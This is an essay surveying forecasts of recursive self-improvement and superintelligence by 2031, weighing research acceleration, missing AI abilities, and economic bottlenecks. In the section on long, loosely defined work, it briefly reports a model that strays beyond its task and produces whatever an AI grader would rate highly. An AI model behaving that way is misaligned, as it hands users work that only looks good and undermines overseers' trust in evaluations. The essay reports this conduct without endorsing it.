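Cotra's argument begins with the two sources of better models, training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If total growth doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply 1.5 times the old total instead of 0.5, so they have to improve three times as fast. Because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

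Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and that AI speeds up only the labour. Under that assumption, making algorithms improve three times as fast requires nine times as much labour, and the full range is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of this gain for the present is tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every day outside the company. This is worth more than ten times as many researchers, because a larger team spends much of its time coordinating.

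Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. Such reports are unreliable, so the agreement only weakly supports her estimate. The estimate also depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as the data from all developers suggest, the first two steps imply a labour gain of about threefold rather than ninefold.

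Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the research that produces still better AI. What she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simplified example, not Cotra's own, shows how this could happen. In this example, Anthropic's research now runs at twice its former speed, and an "old year" is the progress it used to make in twelve months. If each further old year of progress doubles the speed again, the next one takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and any number of them fit into a single year. If doubling the speed takes two old years of progress, the same process lasts two years. If the speed stays at twice the old rate, ten old years of progress take five years.

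METR's public figures are not enough to distinguish between these cases. The factor of 1.9 compares the average pace since October 2025 with the average before it, so it does not show whether the pace was still rising in October 2026. Mowshowitz lists earlier estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7, but both are within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the apparent upward trend may not be real.

The one-year forecast also requires the loop to sustain its own acceleration despite harder problems and limited compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the threshold for Claude Opus 4.8 is roughly a tenfold labour gain, so if Cotra's estimate is right, the loop may be close to that point. Progress on tasks that a computer can grade must also carry over to the work that is hardest to grade, or the result would fall short of superintelligence. Cotra's reasoning makes a very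 fast explosion a serious possibility, but it rests on too many guesses for one year to be the most likely timescale. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that several forecasters nevertheless revised their dates after METR's assessment.

### The work people still direct

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that suggested to them that AI might soon do so. By Anthropic's measure, Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the research and development work the company assessed in August.

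OpenAI's records show that its agents became more successful at researchers' tasks, including longer ones, between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Research code was the largest category of the agents' output in January, and help with technical problems and monitoring of training runs have both grown considerably since. One team stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix their experiments because so few people came. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

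People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system or stop. In July, for example, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security.

AI already speeds up AI research considerably, but people still choose what it works on. How long they continue to do so depends largely on whether AI can acquire the judgement to choose well. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and intends to keep it under human supervision.

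## The argument from abilities AI still lacks

Many people who doubt that superintelligence is near accept that AI already speeds up AI research. They think current systems lack some ability that human experts rely on, and that more progress of the same kind will not produce it. This argument rules out superintelligence by the end of 2031 only if superintelligence requires that ability and AI systems continue to lack it until then.

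In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, imagined systems that are extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark, but whose skills never transfer to real work and that still cannot keep learning after training. Millidge thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to models' poor judgement and weakness at checking themselves. Schulman said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, and the areas where it is still weak then hold back the rest.

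### Learning from experience after training

A new employee gets better at a job over months and remembers what they learn. AI researchers call this ability in machines continual learning. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) base much of their case on AI's lack of this ability, since a model's weights stay fixed between prompts. Even an agent's goal is stored outside the model, and a program has to feed it back in at every step.

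One way round this is memory, where a program saves text from earlier work and gives it back to the model later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a set of unfamiliar games, the model's best score was 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's own software also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. The model was the same both times, so a system can learn a good deal during a task even though the model's weights are fixed.

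But learning a game involves much less than learning a job, and notes can hold only what someone can put into words. Patel (2026) observes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor.

Retraining is the other way to make up for the fact that individual models don't learn from experience. A company can train its next model on records of what the last one did, and every copy then gets the lesson at once. This lets a series of models learn from experience, but the process is slow and the company decides which lessons to include. The gap between AI and people is closing for single tasks, but there is little sign yet of a system that gets steadily better at one job for a year, as a person does.

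### Learning from few examples

People can often pick up a new skill after a few attempts. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, and he created the ARC tests to compare machines with people on this ability. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules of each game and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them.

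The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 came out, and that the test's creators took this as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

GPT-6 Astra closed that gap within months. With OpenAI's memory software, it needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more trial and error than people, even on games it could win.

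The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real problems lack. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. Counting moves also leaves out what a model learned in training, which Riemer and Peter estimate involves more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge, so by that standard the model may still learn less efficiently than a person. But sceptics can no longer say that AI needs thousands of attempts to learn something new.

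### Reliability on long, loosely defined work

Much professional work takes weeks, and nobody can specify in advance exactly what a good result would look like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what the user wanted. It tends to stray beyond the task and to produce whatever an AI grader would rate highly. Mowshowitz had thought that models were past this stage, so they can get worse at this as well as better. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

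A researcher at Epoch AI tested AI on parts of their own job. One task was to reproduce an interactive web page for a complex economic model. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, built a page that ran but had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. The researcher gave AI a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on the first attempt by the end of 2026, and a 50 per cent chance by late 2027.

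Time horizons have lengthened quickly, but METR measures them on tasks with clear criteria for success, and OpenAI's researchers still often have to step in when their agents work on longer tasks. AI is clearly improving at long tasks, though it is much less certain that it is improving nearly as fast at vague ones. Schulman describes a cycle in which people greet each new model as AGI, then start to find it dumb after a month or so of use.

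### Physical skill

Riemer and Peter regard human intelligence as inseparable from a living body that learns by acting in the world. Marcus's tests for AI once included cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. Such tasks illustrate Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, and badly at tasks any toddler can do.

AI lags in physical skill partly because it has little data to learn from. People have written down a great deal of what they know, but very little about things like how hard to grip a wet glass. Developers can train robots in simulation instead, but skills learned there often fail on real objects, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Evidence of rapid progress in 2026 is much weaker for robots than for mathematics or programming. Of the abilities in this debate, physical skill looks the least likely to reach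 the human level soon.

Physical skill is also the ability that superintelligence needs least, since a system could outdo the best experts in intellectual fields without being able to load a dishwasher. Clumsiness would matter in fields such as surgery or experimental chemistry, where some of the expertise is manual. Even there, a machine could do the thinking while people carried out its instructions.

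### Choosing good questions

Mathematics is the hardest case for the view that AI lacks something essential. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach until the model got ahead of him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

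Earlier that autumn, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. It proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. People had already done some of the groundwork. According to a comment in *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem with AI tools and published proofs of related results. Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained on their drafts, which they had been entering into its programming tool, Codex.

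Even so, Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one layer of mathematics. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebraic manipulation after that, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. Ord considers asking the right questions and opening new fields to be higher layers than proof.

There are too many possible mathematical questions to go through one by one. The number of statements that could fit on one line of a journal exceeds the number of particles in the observable universe. If a machine could prove any true statement in a microsecond and worked through them all, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians find such questions more or less directly, without listing the dull ones.

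Ord also quantifies how much of a discovery lies in the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the question of whether it is true already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one. New fields are rarer still. Someone could have explained the key ideas of higher-dimensional, curved and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet no one developed them for another two thousand years.

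Ord wrote this in August and found very little evidence either way about whether AI can do such things. There was no good benchmark for them and therefore no good training signal, though AI might still learn them "very swiftly". The later proofs do not settle the question, because people had posed the problems. But to find a long proof, a system must pick the useful intermediate statements out of an astronomical number, which is a limited version of the skill Ord describes. It is easier because the system can judge a step by whether it helps prove the final theorem, while a mathematician has no test that definite for whether a new field is worth opening.

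*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, from March 2026, describes how feedback from the research community can serve as a signal for training models to recognise and propose ideas with more impact. A model trained this way learns what researchers already value, which is useful but may not help it see what they have all missed.

Results from tests of AI's research judgement vary greatly with how much of the question people have already settled. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI research. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the experimental compute (a 2.3-fold advantage, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

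This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The models now reach a given result much sooner, while their best results are improving no faster than before. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results.

AI models still appear to be worse than experienced researchers at judging which project to start. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and other researchers scored an estimated 77. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points, and almost no model did clearly better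 than chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and note that Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions.

The standard is unreliable, however. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same problem in political science when they compared models' proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading figure in the field. Graders preferred the study designs of almost every leading model released in 2026 to Snyder's, whereas they preferred GPT-4's only 9 per cent of the time. They mostly thought the models' questions were less valuable than Snyder's. But the human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were good, and Hall and Myers wonder whether there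 is any objective quality for AI to learn.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested models' research proposals without using graders. They showed the models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the resulting proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. The test measures resemblance to human researchers' work, so a good idea that nobody published in 2026 would count as a failure.

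### Marcus's ten tests

In December 2024, Marcus turned his own list of missing abilities into a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. In his 2026 reply to Altman, Marcus counted "no more than two" that AI could already do.

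The terms are more generous than that count suggests, because a task qualifies if it is technically feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of compute and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has built the system. The table applies that rule to the evidence as of December 2026.

| Task | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers | Models can process video, but there is no clear demonstration of the whole task | Unclear |
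| Answer questions about the plot and characters of a new novel | A whole novel fits into a model's input, and this is now ordinary use | Probably |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Agents can check each fact against a source, but the quality is a matter of taste | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3, but its games are abstract and turn-based | Partly |
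| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | A program can look up every case cited | Probably |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | AI writes programs of this length, but few programs by anyone are free of bugs | Disputable |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No convincing example | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No convincing example | No |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | AI has solved famous problems, but people chose them | Disputable |
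| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | AI wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, which is far harder than most such conversions | Very probably |

Marcus's count therefore looks too low. Three of the tasks are probably achievable already, and a lenient judge might accept as many as seven. For the proofs, the system has to convert all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but only papers that build on results already in the formal libraries count.

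Marcus could win the bet even if AI acquired all seven ordinary abilities on the list, because Brundage would still need a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed the effect of this in January 2025, when forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. The same forecasters were 99 per cent sure that AI would read novels reliably before 2030 and 90 per cent sure that it would convert proofs.

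### Whether checkable targets are enough

Patel (2026) accepts that AI is weak at posing questions but doubts that this will hold it back for long. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* reverses Ord's observation, noting that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. In mathematics, people want understanding, so the idea of group theory matters more than the answer to any one puzzle. AI companies care more about answers than understanding. They want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they can measure that. Working through thousands of possible recipes would be tedious, but far more valuable than working through thousands of random conjectures.

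Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because its central mechanism was already known. If many advances, like this one, combine existing ideas, a persistent system that has read everything is well placed to find them.

Some AI methods developed for narrow tasks have proved useful much more widely. The transformer's inventors wanted to beat the best translation systems, but their design was also good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, then found that the method worked for much more. Patel expects AI that is good mainly at AI research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and so to produce successors that are good at everything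 else. He now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Cindy Wu objected on the social network X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Wu thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague ideas such as good judgement into something a program can score, without leaving loopholes for the model to exploit. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters a new video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Better data matters too, but Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, found that the main improvements in the first stage of training came from better filtering and AI-generated text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without being experts in anything else.

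This answer is good for the first stage of training, where better prediction has reliably brought broader ability, but less convincing for the later stage, in which models practise on graded tasks. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure what still separated AI from general intelligence. A model mastered it within months, but much still separated the two, so the test's creators had to look for another. GPT-6.2 Astra's habit of pleasing graders is also what we would expect if Wu's objection is right.

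In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe how their AI agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving the models' other abilities. That is real research, and it supports Patel. But people had already built public benchmarks for this kind of behaviour, so the agents started after the part that Wu considers hard.

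The disagreement depends on what the next advances will be like. If they resemble the transformer, AI can find them by testing on almost anything measurable, and the vaguer abilities may follow. If each kind of judgement needs its own carefully built set of graded tasks, people will have to keep building those sets, and progress towards superintelligence will be slower and more uneven than Patel expects.

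### The record of earlier claims

Many claims about what AI cannot do are now out of date. Two years before his essay, Patel himself asked why language models never used their vast knowledge to make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating itself and that gains in self-improvement experiments levelled off after a round or two. Within a year, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. El Louadi's claim that people had originated every major new design has held up better, since METR also found that AI still needs human help with the most important parts of training.

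Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the public and people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting underestimated it most, and that AI experts were also too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

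But bold forecasts have often failed too. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent ones, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad had come true. The failures included the forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Musk's prediction that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus had offered to bet against Musk's prediction in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

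The sceptics' failed predictions were mostly about particular tests, while the enthusiasts' were mostly about whole jobs or intelligence in general. This is the pattern Millidge described, in which AI passes test after test but changes less than people expected. It may also reflect which claims are easy to refute. A precise claim that AI cannot do something gives developers a target to work on, which a vague claim does not. So if an ability can be graded, AI's lack of it today is poor evidence that AI will still lack it in 2031. The record is a much weaker guide to abilities that nobody yet knows how to grade, such as judging which questions are worth asking.

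## The argument from slow adoption and physical limits

Some sceptics grant that AI may soon acquire most of the abilities it still lacks, but doubt that the world would then change quickly. People have to build products around a new technology, learn to use them and reorganise their work. Running a medical trial or building a power station also takes years, however clever the designers are.

The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They expect the same of AI even if research on AI methods speeds up without limit.

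### From invention to everyday work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which a new method changes society into four stages. The examples in the table follow Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as the essay.

| Stage | What happens | Example from programming |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that give AI new abilities | Large language models |
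| Innovation | Companies turn those abilities into products | A code editor with AI built in |
| Adoption | People decide to use the products and learn how | Individuals use AI to make simple apps |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and customs change to suit the technology | Firms write software for one customer at a time |

Diffusion usually takes longest. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently and giving workers more autonomy. Nearly 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on productivity.

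Innovation can also be slow when AI has to learn in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of games against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data, but progress has taken more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same difficulty wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy.

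They also distrust figures that count only how many people have tried AI. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. But chatbots are free to try, whereas computers were expensive, and the comparison leaves out how many hours people spend on either. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they noted that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day.

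That example also counts against them. Use of reasoning rose dramatically after a single OpenAI release, GPT-5, which switched to it automatically. This suggests that adoption had been slow partly because the menu was badly designed, and not only because people were slow to change their habits.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main claim but now take recursive self-improvement much more seriously. Their original essay gave it a few sentences, but in a footnote to their 2025 guide they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieved it. In the guide, they also withdrew their earlier view that people who felt AI was spreading unusually fast were simply biased. New abilities now reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if most decide not to.

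By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation whose first question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

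Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the bottlenecks. For example, they ask whether regulators could accept more testing by computer simulation if clinical trials delay new drugs. This is sensible, but it makes the forecast of "decades" less secure, because the delay depends partly on how hard people try to shorten it.

### Why the slowest task sets the pace

Economists have a more exact version of the argument. In the 1960s, William Baumol observed that some services hardly get more productive. Quiggin (2012) notes in *Singularity review repost* that a haircut or a restaurant meal takes as much work as it did a century ago, so a growing share of the workforce has ended up in services. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later used Baumol's idea in a model of AI and economic growth. Charles Jones calls the slow tasks weak links. His standard illustration is the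 space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed while almost everything else worked.

Thorstad's example of a ten-hour job also applies to a firm's output. Suppose ten building surveyors each work 40 hours a week, and each report takes nine hours of desk work and one hour of walking round the building. They produce 40 reports a week. If AI makes the desk work instant, they can spend all their time on visits and produce 400 a week. An even better AI would not increase that number, because a surveyor must still spend an hour inspecting each building.

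If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the job AI can do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

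Software engineering roughly matches the first row. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. Engineers also have to find out what customers need, test the program, fit it into the customer's systems and take responsibility for it. If AI didn't help with those other tasks, instant coding and debugging would make engineers only about 50% more productive.

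The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so if nothing could replace the other 98 per cent, an infinite supply of software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones, who notes that although a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, "you and I are not 100 million times more productive", and the American economy has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

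But a ceiling on output does not by itself make growth slow. If AI took over 90 per cent of all work and output rose tenfold, annual growth would be 8 per cent if the rise took 30 years and 26 per cent if it took ten. The ceiling also lasts only while the last tenth of the work cannot be automated. With a good enough drone, for example, on-site work would no longer limit a surveying firm's output.

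Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so a task handed to a machine keeps yielding gains long afterwards. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a discussion with the two economists. But as automated tasks get cheaper, the tasks left to people make up a larger share of costs, and growth speeds up only slowly. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate substantially until machines can do the vast majority of the weak links.

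How long that takes is very uncertain. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by then and thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The theory of weak links cannot show which figure is right, because the figures depend largely on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks, which is what believers and sceptics disagree about.

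### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a response to Kurzweil's book, the economist John Quiggin assumed that computing would keep getting about a thousand times cheaper every 20 years and asked what people would do with it.

People might keep using computers for mostly the same things as before. Computing would then become almost free, its contribution to growth would shrink towards zero, and the rest of the economy would carry on as usual. Alternatively, digital technology might take over one activity after another, and each would start to improve at the pace of computers. This had already happened in communications, where productivity grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, until the growth rate jumped to about 70 per cent around 1990 as broadband replaced slow modems. Quiggin thought that a few years of growth at that rate across the economy would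 make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if it was not exactly Kurzweil's singularity.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it if the elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1. If the price halves ten times in 20 years, spending doubles with an elasticity of 1.1 and falls by half with 0.9. With 1.5 it rises 32-fold, which would raise an industry's share of a fixed total from 2 per cent to 64 per cent. Steady growth of the familiar kind requires an elasticity very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge.

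He suggested that the economy might stay on it because most problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where each equal step in accuracy takes several times as much computing as the last. Ever cheaper computing would then bring only steady improvement. In 2005 he put the elasticity slightly above 1. Information technology has remained a few per cent of American output since the 1980s, despite an enormous fall in price, so he seems to have been about right.

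In October, Quiggin (2026) reprinted his old review in *The Singularity has been postponed*, presenting it as still the relevant analysis. The subtitle puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power". The review has held up well as an account of the economy. But its argument about the elasticity of demand concerns how much computing people buy and how that affects growth, so it can't predict when machines will outthink people. AI could also change the effect on growth, because if computers can now do most of what lawyers, analysts and engineers do, computing has many more activities to take over than it had in 2005.

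### What the figures show in late 2026

So far, the economy looks much as these sceptics expected. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend.

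Counting layoffs blamed on AI can overstate or understate its effect on employment. Narayanan looked at companies that had blamed AI for dismissing software engineers and found that all of them were under financial pressure anyway. The count also misses companies that use AI to avoid hiring. Narayanan's better evidence comes from occupations where AI has performed well for years. Machine translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is no limit to what people might want translated.

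He also argues that firms automate so little because AI agents are unreliable. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent gives the same result every time and whether it can detect its own failures. A company can hand over tasks if an agent always completes the same 70 per cent of them, but if the 30 per cent it fails are unpredictable, someone has to check everything.

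The clearest sign of a weak link is in science. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and almost half used it every day. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. These are the scientists' own impressions, but they fit the surveyors' example well. If hypotheses become easier to generate but not to test, the backlog grows.

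In a 2025 conversation published by Epoch AI, the researcher Ege Erdil conceded that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics but thought this mattered little for economic growth. He argued that technology may need mathematics but also needs hundreds of other things, so automating mathematics alone leaves the rest as bottlenecks. AI has since solved many open problems and helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, with no visible effect on the economy. This fits Erdil's prediction so far, though a few months is too short for a theorem to change an industry.

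The supply of chips and electricity limits AI itself, but the figures here support the sceptics' case less strongly. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, but five more years at the slower rate would still raise the computing power sold each quarter nearly a hundredfold.

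That would be hard to keep up. The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers in September, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If computing grew a hundredfold and each calculation needed a tenth of the energy, the chips would still use ten times as much electricity. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so growth could slow a good deal before the end of 2031, though nothing in the present figures suggests that it is about to stop.

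### Superintelligence inside a laboratory

All of this evidence is about the economy, and superintelligence might not show up there first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied this way to Narayanan in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025). In the scenario, AI takes over programming inside an AI company, then the rest of AI research, and reaches superintelligence within about a year. New factories go up only afterwards. Kokotajlo agreed with Narayanan that the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025.

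Job figures that show little change are therefore weak evidence against imminent superintelligence, because both men predicted them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong reply to the essay, also argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't mean they will continue like those of electricity.

Kokotajlo also expects the delays to be much shorter once superintelligence exists, with a fully automated economy taking perhaps one year instead of 20. He bases this on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to building aircraft. He supposes that superintelligent planners could do something similar in a third or a fifth of the time, with governments cutting regulations for fear of losing a race between the United States and China. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because wartime planners had factories and trained workers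 to convert, and there is no comparable stock of robots to repurpose.

Narayanan answered by disputing the idea of superintelligence itself. He thinks chess is unusual because people play it badly for lack of computing power, while most tasks are more like writing, where the limits are knowledge of the world and disagreement about what is good. In his 2026 talk he added that no intelligence could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic, and that a surprising number of tasks have similar limits which people have nearly reached. He may be right about some of these tasks, but his argument requires this to be true of most expert work. AI has just settled mathematical questions that people had failed to settle for generations, which shows how far below the limit experts can be.

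Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect society to change later than AI does, but a much weaker reason to expect superhuman AI to be late. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

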